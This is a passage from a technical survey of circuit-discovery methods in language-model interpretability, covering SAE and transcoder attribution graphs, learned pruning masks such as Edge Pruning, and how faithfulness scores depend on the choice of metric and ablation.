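The score also depends on both how sparse the connections are and how well the SAEs reconstruct activations, because it compares each subcircuit with the original model. In the third layer, the strongest Jacobian penalty made the connections much sparser but the SAEs less accurate, and it made the score 2.6 times worse. When Fillingham and colleagues instead compared the subcircuits with the model running on both SAEs' full reconstructions, the same penalty made the score about 11 times better.

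*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) trains each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. In eight language models, this produced a closer match between adjacent layers than comparable SAEs did.

### When an ablation changes the selection

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often swaps like the one between Q and R happen in real SAEs. A feature's margin is how far its score must move, with all other scores fixed, for the feature to enter or leave the selection. In the example, Q's margin is 0.05.

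Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs on adjacent layers of small Pythia models. Ablating one feature in the earlier SAE changed which features the later SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. Reducing the earlier feature by only 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

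In a pair of ReLU SAEs, an ablation moved at least one feature across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The jump at the cutoff therefore does more damage than a feature turning on or off.

The usual prediction, which Li calls the standard graph, applies the estimated score changes only to features that were already selected. Li's margin graph adds the estimated change to every score and then reapplies the selection rule. It is exact in the example with P, Q and R because the effects there are linear. On the main Pythia-70M pair, it reduced the median error after an ablation from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. With ReLU SAEs, the standard graph already had a fairly low median error of 0.075, and reapplying the selection rule lowered it to 0.022.

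This advantage disappeared when Li ablated all 16 active features of the main pair at once, with an error of 0.670 for the margin graph and 0.631 for the standard graph. The results for single features therefore don't carry over to circuit tests. Integrated gradients followed by a new selection kept the error at or below 0.124 on this pair. At the numbers of ablations Li timed on a data-centre GPU, rerunning the model was also faster than building the margin graph for researchers who need only the changed coefficients.

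Better predictions of the coefficients did not lead to better predictions of the model's behaviour. On subject-verb agreement, Li wrote each graph's predicted coefficients into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true change from the ablation:

| Prediction | Mean absolute error in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
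| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The SAE's error term explains this reversal. When R replaces Q, the decoded activation loses 1.20 of one direction and gains 1.19 of another. If the directions are perpendicular, the decoded activation changes by about 1.7, even if the model's real activation has hardly changed. A recomputed error term would cancel the excess, but Li's test kept the old one, so the margin graph added the whole change. The test covers one task and one pair of SAEs, and Li leaves open whether better coefficient predictions would select more faithful circuits.

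The same problem affects paths through several layers. Li predicted coefficients two layers ahead by first decoding the predicted change at the middle layer. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. When Li instead carried the change through both layers in the residual stream, without the middle SAE, the error was 0.053. A path of features may be easier to read, but each SAE along it can lose information that the target depends on.

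Features near the cutoff also make circuits hard to compare between SAEs. Li rewrote the connections of one SAE pair in terms of the features of another pair, trained from a different random start. This recovered 85% of the connections' squared size with all of the second pair's features, but only 47% with just the active ones. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff.

### Linear effects through transcoders

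Another approach changes the units so that one feature's effect on another no longer has to be approximated. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this in GPT-2 small by holding the attention weights at their values for the given input and replacing each MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so its features replace the MLP's nonlinear computation.

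An earlier feature then contributes its coefficient times a fixed number to a later score. Along the direct path through the residual stream, this number is **e**ⱼ · **v**ᵢ, the same for every input. The only nonlinear step left is the ReLU inside each feature.

Ge and colleagues also changed the order of pruning. Suppose feature *a* contributes 0.3 to the target through *b* and 0.3 through *c*, and the researcher removes every feature that scores below 0.5. Ordinary attribution keeps *a*, which scores 0.6, but removes *b* and *c*, so *a* can no longer affect the target. Their Hierarchical Attribution stops the gradient at *b* and *c* as soon as their scores fall below 0.5, so no gradient reaches *a* and it is removed too. On 20 IOI prompts, the method gave more faithful circuits than ordinary attribution at every circuit size they tested.

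After pruning, the target's activation equals the sum of the scores of the graph's starting nodes, such as word embeddings. This sum gives the circuit's score without another run of the model.

One target was a feature in an early attention layer that is active inside square brackets. On the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature supplied 104% of the target's activation at a "1" and 314% at the "3". These figures exceed 100% because other features lower the activation. At the "3", the inner bracket has already closed, and closing-bracket features suppress the target. About 84% of the opening-bracket feature's contribution passed through a single attention head.

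Ge and colleagues never ablate anything in the forward pass, which they see as an advantage because other heads cannot compensate and distort the score. But the score also doesn't measure what the original model would do with only the circuit intact, because the attention weights still come from the full model.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed this approach in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One feature can therefore replace a chain of similar features that pass the same information from layer to layer.

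An 18-layer model with these transcoders in place of its MLPs produced the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues made the match exact by adding each MLP's reconstruction error as a constant and freezing the attention weights and normalization factors at their original values.

The resulting attribution graph has nodes for the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the most likely outputs. An edge's weight is the source's coefficient times its fixed effect on the target's score, and a feature's score is the sum of its incoming edge weights. A score of 1.5 might consist of 1.0 from one feature, 0.8 from another and −0.3 from an error node. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds such graphs with single-layer transcoders, also stops gradients at the features in between, so each edge measures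 only the source's direct effect on the target.

These graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues pruned them by influence:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge, and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix *A*.
2. Add up the paths of every length: *B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix.
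3. Read each node's influence on the output from *B*, and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of it.
4. Score the remaining edges in the same way, and keep those that account for 98%.

This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores, as defined in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of paths from input to output that pass only through features, with each path weighted by its strength. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output.

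Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from feature B and 20% from an error node. B gets half of its input from feature A and half from an error node, and A gets everything from an input token. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4. For completeness, the shares are 0.8 for the output, 0.5 for B and 1 for A, and their influences are 1, 0.8 and 0.4:

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.73

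An explanation that breaks off on the way back to the input counts partially toward the completeness score but not toward the replacement score. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Single-layer transcoders need longer paths, which can break off at more points.

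Nodes pruned from the graph count as errors. On an acronym prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70, while a looser setting kept 236 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.87.

Both scores are computed without ablation, so they don't measure faithfulness. They also ignore the sign of the edges, so a large positive and a large negative input count as two strong inputs even if they cancel. Both scores are higher for larger sets of units, so comparisons need to use the same number of active units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that the complete set of MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because neurons leave no reconstruction error. With 10 to 100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the strongest neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

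*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved both reconstruction and sparsity in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by changing how features are selected. Its transcoder keeps the 360 highest-ranked features for each token across all 36 layers, instead of a fixed number per layer. It left 27% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32% for a JumpReLU version with 452 active features. However, under this rule, whether a feature is active depends on the features in all other layers. Strengthening a feature in layer 30 could switch off one in layer 3, although the original model sends no information from later layers to earlier ones.

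### Checks on the original model

An attribution graph describes the model with transcoders, which may respond to changes differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graphs by changing features in that model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path handles the last digit and others handle the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size paths mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

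They also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of the ablation. This is good evidence that the graphs rank connections sensibly, but freezing attention in the original model too made the test easier, because it nearly guarantees that direct effects will match. Such tests are more informative when they compare effects on features further along the path.

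When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An edge between nearby features is therefore more reliable than a long path.

Freezing attention also leaves some behaviours unexplained. In a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter "B" from the correct option, but not why the model attended to that option. Ge and colleagues partly addressed this by splitting a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

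The graphs also omit inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known names suppress features for being unable to answer. When the model answers a question about a famous person, part of the explanation is that these "can't answer" features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that a single ablation would activate. Li's margins offer a way to find them without running every ablation.

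### A negative result in GPT-2 small

Before turning to transcoders, researchers hoped that edges between ordinary SAE features would explain a model's predictions step by step. In a LessWrong post, David Udell described a project that tried this in GPT-2 small. The project used the method of Marks and colleagues, but with the loss as the target and no corrupted inputs.

The post examines five prompts, such as "Copyright (C" and "To be or not to be, that is the". The top feature promoted the model's most likely next token in only two of them, a closing parenthesis in one and "question" in the other. The strongest edges into these two features did not help explain them, because the edges came from features with no clear meaning and from one for casual exclamations. Two of the three source features were the same for both prompts, although the predictions were unrelated.

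Udell concluded that SAEs trained on single layers can't be combined into full explanations, and credited the success of Anthropic's graphs to their cross-layer features. The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of five prompts in a small model. Anthropic's best examples come from a much larger model, so model size could account for part of the difference. Udell also assessed whether people can understand the edges, not whether the circuits are faithful, and a circuit can preserve its target well even if nobody can interpret its connections.

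## Learning by gradient descent which units to keep

The methods described so far score each unit separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. Other pruning methods search directly for a good combination of units. Researchers freeze the model's weights, give every unit a mask value between 0 and 1, and use gradient descent to find mask values that preserve the target while keeping few units.

### The objective

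A unit with original value *a* and ablated value *a*′ takes the value

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *a*′

where *m* is its mask value. At *m* = 1 the unit works normally, and at *m* = 0 it carries only its ablated value. Training minimises

loss = *D*(full model, masked model) + λ × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ)

The first term, *D*, measures how much the masked model differs from the full one, for example by the KL divergence between their predictions. The constant λ sets the penalty for each unit kept, so raising it produces a smaller circuit.

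When every mask value is 1, the derivative of the target with respect to a unit's mask value is the unit's attribution patching score with the opposite sign. Attribution patching computes these scores once and ranks the units by them. Mask training changes all the mask values slightly, recomputes the derivatives in the partly ablated model, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps.

The repetition helps with units that act together. In the earlier example *y* = min(1, *a*₁ + *a*₂), with both units equal to 1, a ranking by gradient scores would discard both units. Let *D* be (1 − *y*)² and λ be 0.1:

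| Units kept | *y* | *D* | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The best binary mask keeps one of the two units. Gradient descent doesn't discard both because *D* starts to rise once their mask values sum to less than 1.

Mask training also avoids leaving disconnected units in a circuit, which can happen when each unit is scored separately. Suppose an early feature affects the target only through a later one. Once the later feature's mask value reaches 0, the early feature no longer affects the target. Its mask value then gets a gradient only from the penalty, so training removes the feature.

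But the objective doesn't reward completeness. The mask in the table leaves out a unit that could do the same job as the one it keeps, and including that unit would only raise the loss.

### From soft masks to binary ones

Every mask value in a circuit must be 0 or 1, but plain gradient descent can settle on values in between. If both mask values in the example start equal, they stay equal and end at 0.475. The loss is then 0.0975, slightly lower than the best binary mask's 0.1. Rounding both values down would remove both units and destroy the target. Researchers use several methods to avoid this.

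Hard-concrete masks are random during training. At each step, the software draws a number *u* between 0 and 1 for every unit and computes

*s* = σ((log(*u* / (1 − *u*)) + log α) / β)

*m* = min(1, max(0, 1.2*s* − 0.1))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and α is the number that training adjusts for each unit. The second line stretches *s* slightly beyond that range and cuts off the excess, so any *s* below 1/12 gives a mask value of exactly 0 and any *s* above 11/12 gives exactly 1. Many units are therefore fully on or fully off during training. The penalty uses the probability that each unit's mask value is nonzero, which has a simple formula and a usable derivative.

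Continuous sparsification computes each mask value as σ(β*s*), without random draws. Training adjusts *s*, and β increases during training. As β goes from 1 to 10, the mask value rises from 0.62 to 0.99 for *s* = 0.5 and falls from 0.38 to 0.01 for *s* = −0.5. After training, researchers keep the units whose *s* is positive.

With a surrogate gradient, the masks are binary from the start. A step function turns each unit on if its parameter is positive and off otherwise, so every forward pass runs a real candidate circuit. The slope of a step function is zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid instead, which makes the gradient approximate.

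A penalty can also favour binary mask values directly. *S^3martCirc* (2026) adds a penalty of ½ × *v*(1 − *v*) for each mask coefficient *v*. This penalty is zero when *v* is 0 or 1 and largest when *v* is 0.5.

### Edge Pruning

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applied hard-concrete masks to the edges of a transformer. A removed edge carries the value from the corrupted input, and *D* is the KL divergence. Because each component receives its own blend of clean and corrupted values, the model can't use one shared residual stream and has to store every earlier component's output separately, which takes more memory.

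Two changes made the search work at small circuit sizes. Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the fixed λ with penalty terms that push the share of removed edges towards a target, which they raised gradually during training. They also gave each component its own mask value, which multiplies the mask values of all its outgoing edges. With edge masks alone, training tended to stop while too many edges remained.

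They compared the method with EAP and ACDC on four tasks in GPT-2 small, using separate examples for the search and the test. On IOI with 30 sentence templates and 96.6% of the edges removed, the results were:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
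| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

For comparison, guessing at random between the two names gives a KL divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows with the dataset because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps, while EAP processes every example. Edge Pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness on this task with 2.65 times fewer edges. The advantage was smaller on a single-template version of IOI and on a task about gendered pronouns, where separate scores may already be good enough.

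In another test, Edge Pruning exactly recovered the circuits of two small transformers. The correct circuits were known because a compiler called Tracr had built the models from short programs.

The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, which has 3,872,820 edges. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", either from an instruction or after three worked examples:

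| Prompt | Edges kept | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the circuit | Same answer as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 82.0% | 79.25% | 90.0% |
| Worked examples | 1,464 | 89.25% | 87.25% | 91.25% |

The circuits' accuracy is within three points of the model's, but they give a different answer from the model on about one expression in ten, so comparing accuracy alone would overstate their faithfulness. Each search took around 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, and Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small region of the result.

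When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small from 12 random starting points, the circuits were almost equally faithful, but any two of them usually had a Jaccard index of only 0.5 to 0.7. Some edges are therefore interchangeable with respect to the loss, like the two redundant units in the example. They also removed single edges from the full model and from the circuit. Every edge whose removal affected the model also affected the circuit when removed, but removing some edges affected the circuit slightly and the model not at all. They advise checking any insight from a circuit on the full model.

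### Masks on activations

Continuous sparsification was first used to prune weights, and it originally trained the weights and the mask together. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) froze the weights and applied the mask to activations instead. Each unit was a single entry in the output vector of an attention or MLP module. They mean-ablated the units that the mask removed, used one mask for all token positions, and still trained the mask to match the model's output.

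They trained a model with about 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols, and then searched for one circuit per operation. Faithfulness, here 1 minus a normalised distance between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, was above 0.94 for operations on one string and between 0.90 and 0.99 for operations on two. The circuit for putting the second string before the first kept 39% of the activations, so not every circuit was small. On models built with Tracr, the method recovered every neuron of the known circuits.

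Averaging over all output positions can inflate a faithfulness score. On the swap task, the copy circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.64, but it scored 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping require different symbols. The circuit had kept none of the swapping behaviour, and its higher score came from the symbols that both operations leave in place.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that zero ablation and mean ablation led to notably different sets of units, even when both circuits were highly faithful. They acknowledge that their objective doesn't guarantee completeness.

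*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) trains hard-concrete masks on whole attention and MLP blocks, attention heads and individual neurons at the same time. Turning off a block turns off everything inside it, so training can discard large parts of the model quickly and still select among the smaller units in what remains. Removed units take the values they have on the corrupted input.

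In GPT-2 small, this produced smaller circuits than Edge Pruning, but less faithful ones:

| Task | Heads removed, Edge Pruning | Heads removed, multi-granular | KL divergence, Edge Pruning | KL divergence, multi-granular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 43% | 76% | 0.169 | 0.466 |
| Gendered pronouns | 72% | 78% | 0.070 | 0.337 |
| Greater-Than | 75% | 94% | 0.044 | 0.048 |

The smaller circuit lost almost no faithfulness on Greater-Than, but not on the other tasks. The multi-granular circuits also left out 60% to 91% of the MLP neurons. Edge Pruning does not mask individual neurons, so it can remove them only by disconnecting a whole MLP. This part of the comparison therefore reflects the units each method can prune more than the quality of its search.

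Haider and colleagues' loss also includes a term that rewards the circuit for favoring the correct answer by a set margin, regardless of what the full model does. On IOI, their circuit's average logit difference was 5.0, compared with 3.6 for Edge Pruning's circuit. Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 for the full model on similar sentences. A higher logit difference therefore indicates better task performance but may also mean lower faithfulness.

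The main practical gain is that the search is faster and uses less memory. It took about six minutes and 6 GB of GPU memory, compared with 46 minutes and 33 GB for Edge Pruning. It also ran on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU.

### Starting from attribution scores

Gradient scores and mask training can also be combined, with the scores narrowing the search. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, first ran EAP with a very low threshold, so that it removed only the edges with the weakest scores. They then ran Edge Pruning on the remaining edges and used the EAP scores to set the starting mask values. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of the edges removed:

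| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 69.8% | 3.13 | not reported | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 77.2% | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

The hybrid took 46% less time at almost the same faithfulness. It also kept all four S-inhibition heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. These heads stop other heads from copying the repeated name, so their effect depends on the heads they act on. EAP gave them low scores and dropped some when it was used alone to find a small circuit.

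This result depends on the low threshold, because the second stage could not have identified these heads as important if the first had removed them. Gu and colleagues did not tune the threshold and tested only one task in one model, so it is unclear how low it must be for other tasks and models.

### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made circuits easier to find by training transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, up to about 999 in 1,000. They then pruned each model separately for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

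The units are neurons, attention channels, and the individual reads from and writes to the residual stream. Ablation sets a unit to its average over the training data. The search works as follows:

1. Give every unit a parameter between −1 and 1, starting from small random values around a set level.
2. Turn on the units with positive parameters, and run the task.
3. Update the parameters with a surrogate gradient to reduce the task loss plus a constant times the number of active units.
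4. After training, adjust the number of units until the circuit just reaches a chosen task loss, usually 0.15.
5. Rescale and shift the circuit's final logits to correct its confidence.

Gao and colleagues ran this search 256 times for each model and task to tune its settings, and the early results were poor. The tuned masks gave far smaller circuits than a ranking by gradient scores at every task loss tested. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 edges. On average across tasks, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss.

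The search's loss measures performance on the task, not how closely the circuit matches the full model, so a circuit that solved the task in a way the model never uses would score just as well. Gao and colleagues checked that ablating the circuit severely damages the model's performance. They also call mean ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness and say they are unsure whether step 5 is justified in general. Later tests, described below, showed that circuits pruned from weight-sparse models can be unfaithful.

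### SAE features in Gemma 9B

Marks and colleagues needed three SAEs for every layer, which would mean 240 for a model with 80 layers. In an interim report, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) used only four SAEs, placed about ten layers apart in the residual stream. The layers after each SAE receive information from the layers before it only through the residual stream, so all of that information has to pass through the SAE.

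They left out the error terms, which costs less faithfulness with only four SAEs because fewer reconstruction errors accumulate.

The masks used continuous sparsification. Because the prompts followed fixed templates, each feature had its own mask value and average at every token position. Ablation replaced a feature's coefficient with that average, so the circuits didn't need to include features that are equally active on every prompt, such as one that marks the text as Python code. The loss was the mismatch between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's, plus a penalty on the number of features.

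Caples and colleagues compared the masks with the integrated gradients method of Marks and colleagues on four tasks. In the two coding tasks, the model must predict either the first digit of a stored value or "Traceback", the word that begins a Python error message.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Looking up a name in a dictionary | Masks did much better, and integrated gradients failed to recover even half of the performance |
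| Looking up a position in a list | Masks were more faithful at every circuit size |
| Subject-verb agreement | The methods were closer, but masks needed fewer features |
| IOI | Masks did better, but faithful circuits needed many features |

They expected poor results on IOI. A name has to travel from the start of the model to the end, so it needs a feature in each of the four SAEs, even if the layers in between do nothing with it. A circuit that covers many names needs many such features.

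One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features in total. This is a best case, since the dictionary task needed more features than the others. Like Wang and colleagues' 87%, the score is computed without subtracting a baseline.

Caples and colleagues think masks do better than integrated gradients because integrated gradients keeps "orphaned" features, which matter in the full model but have no route to the output within the circuit. They demonstrated this in a toy model, but it remains a hypothesis for Gemma 9B. They propose to test it by recomputing the scores inside the finished circuits.

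### Completeness, stability and a prediction

A trained mask might select features that produce the right logit difference but that the model doesn't normally rely on. To check this, Caples and colleagues drew five random subsets of 14 features from a 55-feature agreement circuit and ablated each subset from both the circuit and the full model. The circuit and the model lost similar amounts of performance in many of the comparisons. Ablating all 55 features from the model reduced its logit difference to zero.

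This result is encouraging, but the test is fairly weak because five random subsets could easily miss the kind of failure that Wang and colleagues found with their targeted search.

The second completeness test measured the full model's performance after ablating circuits of various sizes. Both methods brought performance close to zero on agreement and on the dictionary task, and integrated gradients sometimes came slightly closer. Redundancy could explain this difference. When two features do the same job, the penalty favors a mask that keeps only one, so ablating the circuit leaves the other working.

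To test stability, they trained ten masks with different penalties. The features in the smaller circuits nearly always appeared in the larger ones too, so changing the size did not produce unrelated circuits. They did not vary the starting point of the training, though doing so changed a third or more of the combined edges in most of Bhaskar and colleagues' comparisons.

The most independent evidence comes from a prediction about the full model. The dictionary circuit relied on features that detect repeated tokens. If the requested name had appeared earlier, the model returned a value, and otherwise it predicted an error. These features respond to any repetition, so the circuit predicts that the model will return a value even if the name was not a key. Caples and colleagues tested this with a dictionary whose keys were ages and whose values were names. Looking up "Ethan" should cause an error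 in Python, but Gemma 9B gave "Traceback" a probability of only 7.8% and gave 66% to "1", the first digit of the age next to Ethan's name. They show only one such prompt, but the mask training had not rewarded this result.

### Objections to the Gemma study

Readers of the post objected that widely spaced SAEs show what the model represents but not how it computes those representations. One gave the extreme case of a single SAE at the last layer, where a circuit could reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly but explain next to nothing about how the model arrived at it. Skipping layers could similarly hide important intermediate features.

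Caples and colleagues accepted the main criticism, that their circuits don't show how or when the model computes something, but argued that it is still useful to know which representations matter at a few bottlenecks and how these change from one to the next. They also proposed training SAEs on the difference between the residual stream at two points ten layers apart. Such an SAE would describe what the layers in between had added, so it wouldn't need a feature for a name that merely passes through them. The criticism limits what the 95% figure means, because a circuit with four checkpoints leaves about ten layers of unexamined computation between each checkpoint and the next, and all of those layers keep working normally during the test.

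Another reader noted that an earlier mask method had done no better than ACDC, and asked why masks did better here. Caples and colleagues answered that the earlier comparison had measured overlap with hand-made circuits instead of faithfulness, and that masks may work better on SAE features than on heads and MLPs. They had not repeated the experiment with neurons, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the masks and how much from the features.

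A third reader compared mask training to the lasso, a regression method that penalises the total size of its coefficients. The lasso tends to pick one variable from a group of related ones, and it can miss variables that matter only in combination. The redundancy example shows the same weakness, and Caples and colleagues' completeness tests don't rule it out. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly uses sparse regression on SAE features, to avoid the computation that interventions on large dictionaries require.

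One reader also found an error in the published code that makes the averages used for ablation noisier than they should be. The effect on the reported scores is unknown.

### Training and testing on the same quantity

A faithfulness score is a less independent test of a trained mask than of a gradient ranking, because training has already optimised something very close to it:

| Study | What training improves | What the study reports |
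|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | KL divergence from the full model | KL divergence, logit difference, accuracy |
| Mondorf and colleagues | match with the full model's predictions | distance between predictions, accuracy |
| Haider and colleagues | KL divergence and a margin for the right answer | KL divergence, logit difference, accuracy |
| Gao and colleagues | task loss and circuit size | circuit size at a given task loss |
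| Caples and colleagues | match with the full model's logit difference | ratio of logit differences |

Choosing units can itself be a powerful form of training. Haider and colleagues cite work on the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large enough network with random weights already contains a subnetwork that can do a given task. Mask training could therefore build a new solution from the model's parts instead of finding the one the model already uses. Haider and colleagues think this risk is greater with zero or mean ablation than with corrupted inputs, which push the model towards a wrong answer.

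A learned mask can score perfectly while omitting units with large effects that cancel out. Testing on new examples from the same templates guards against memorising the training prompts but doesn't address this problem. Suppose five units contribute 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and −1 to a logit difference of 4, which is 0 with everything ablated. A mask that keeps the units worth 2, 1.5 and 0.5 reproduces the 4 exactly, so its faithfulness is 1. Ablating those three units leaves 1 − 1 = 0, so the removal score is also perfect. But the circuit omits two units that each have twice the effect of one it includes. Keeping the three largest units by absolute effect would include one of those two and give a faithfulness of either 1.125 or 0.625, which looks worse because both are further from 1.

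The omission would show up only on inputs where the two missing effects no longer cancel. Scoring the circuit with other measures on the usual inputs gives partial protection. Bhaskar and colleagues trained on KL divergence, but their circuits also had better logit or probability differences than those of ACDC and EAP on all four tasks, so their advantage doesn't come only from scoring the quantity they optimised. A changed prompt like the reversed dictionary is a harder test, because the mask wasn't trained on it.

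## How the faithfulness score is calculated

The faithfulness formula does not specify how to measure the target, average over prompts or ablate the units outside the circuit. Each of these choices can change a circuit's score, and some can change it a great deal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

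### Logit difference, accuracy and KL divergence

Suppose that a model can continue "The parents" with only three words, and that its logit difference between "are" and "is" is 0 with everything ablated. Three circuits give these probabilities:

| | "are" | "is" | "were" | Faithfulness (logit difference) | Prefers "are" to "is" | KL, all words | KL, "are" and "is" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
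| Full model | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.00 | yes | 1.19 | 0 |
| Circuit B | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.06 | yes | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Circuit C | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 3.10 | yes | 0.28 | 0.37 |

All the circuits have the same accuracy, since each gives the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Circuit A scores best on logit difference because it has the right ratio between "are" and "is", but it moves most of the probability to "were". Circuit B scores best on KL divergence over all words, even though it has almost lost the preference for the right verb that the circuit is supposed to explain.

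*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) argues for using accuracy, because a few outliers can dominate an average of logit differences and because raw logits don't reflect how people use a language model, which converts them into probabilities first. The second objection is limited, since the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log probabilities. It still applies when both words have become improbable, as in circuit A.

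One objection to the KL divergence is that it compares the probability of every word in the vocabulary. A circuit for one task only has to do that task, so this comparison penalises it for losing unrelated abilities. Circuit A chooses the right number and loses only the model's preference about tense, yet it has by far the worst KL divergence.

The strength of this objection depends on the type of ablation. If the corrupted input differs from the clean one only in the subject's number, the ablated units still carry information about the rest of the sentence, including whatever the model uses to choose a tense, so a high KL divergence is mostly due to the task. Zero ablation, which Yu and colleagues use, removes all information from the ablated units. The circuit then also has to supply the grammar and the tense, which makes the objection much stronger. The last column of the table shows a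 compromise that compares only the probabilities of the candidate answers, rescaled to add up to 1. This measure ignores "were" but still penalises B for its weak preference and C for its exaggerated one.

A more basic limitation is that accuracy only measures whether a circuit can do the task, while an explanation of the model also has to account for the model's confidence and mistakes. The CodeLlama circuits in the previous section had almost the same accuracy as the model but gave a different answer on about one expression in ten. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit, reports a similar case. On subject-verb agreement, the median circuit's accuracy was 77.7%, slightly higher than the original model's 76.4%. But the median KL divergence from the retrained model was 0.254, compared with 0.048 to 0.089 on the other three tasks.

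Reporting several measures avoids having to choose one. Bayat Makou and colleagues measure faithfulness with the KL divergence and report accuracy separately as "sufficiency". They call this accuracy an upper bound on what the circuit could do alone, because the ablated units still pass on information from the corrupted input. Wu and colleagues partly address the "were" problem by subtracting the summed logits of all plural verbs from those of all singular verbs. Very small circuits may have a high KL divergence whichever method found them, as *IBCircuit* (2026) reports for Greater-Than.

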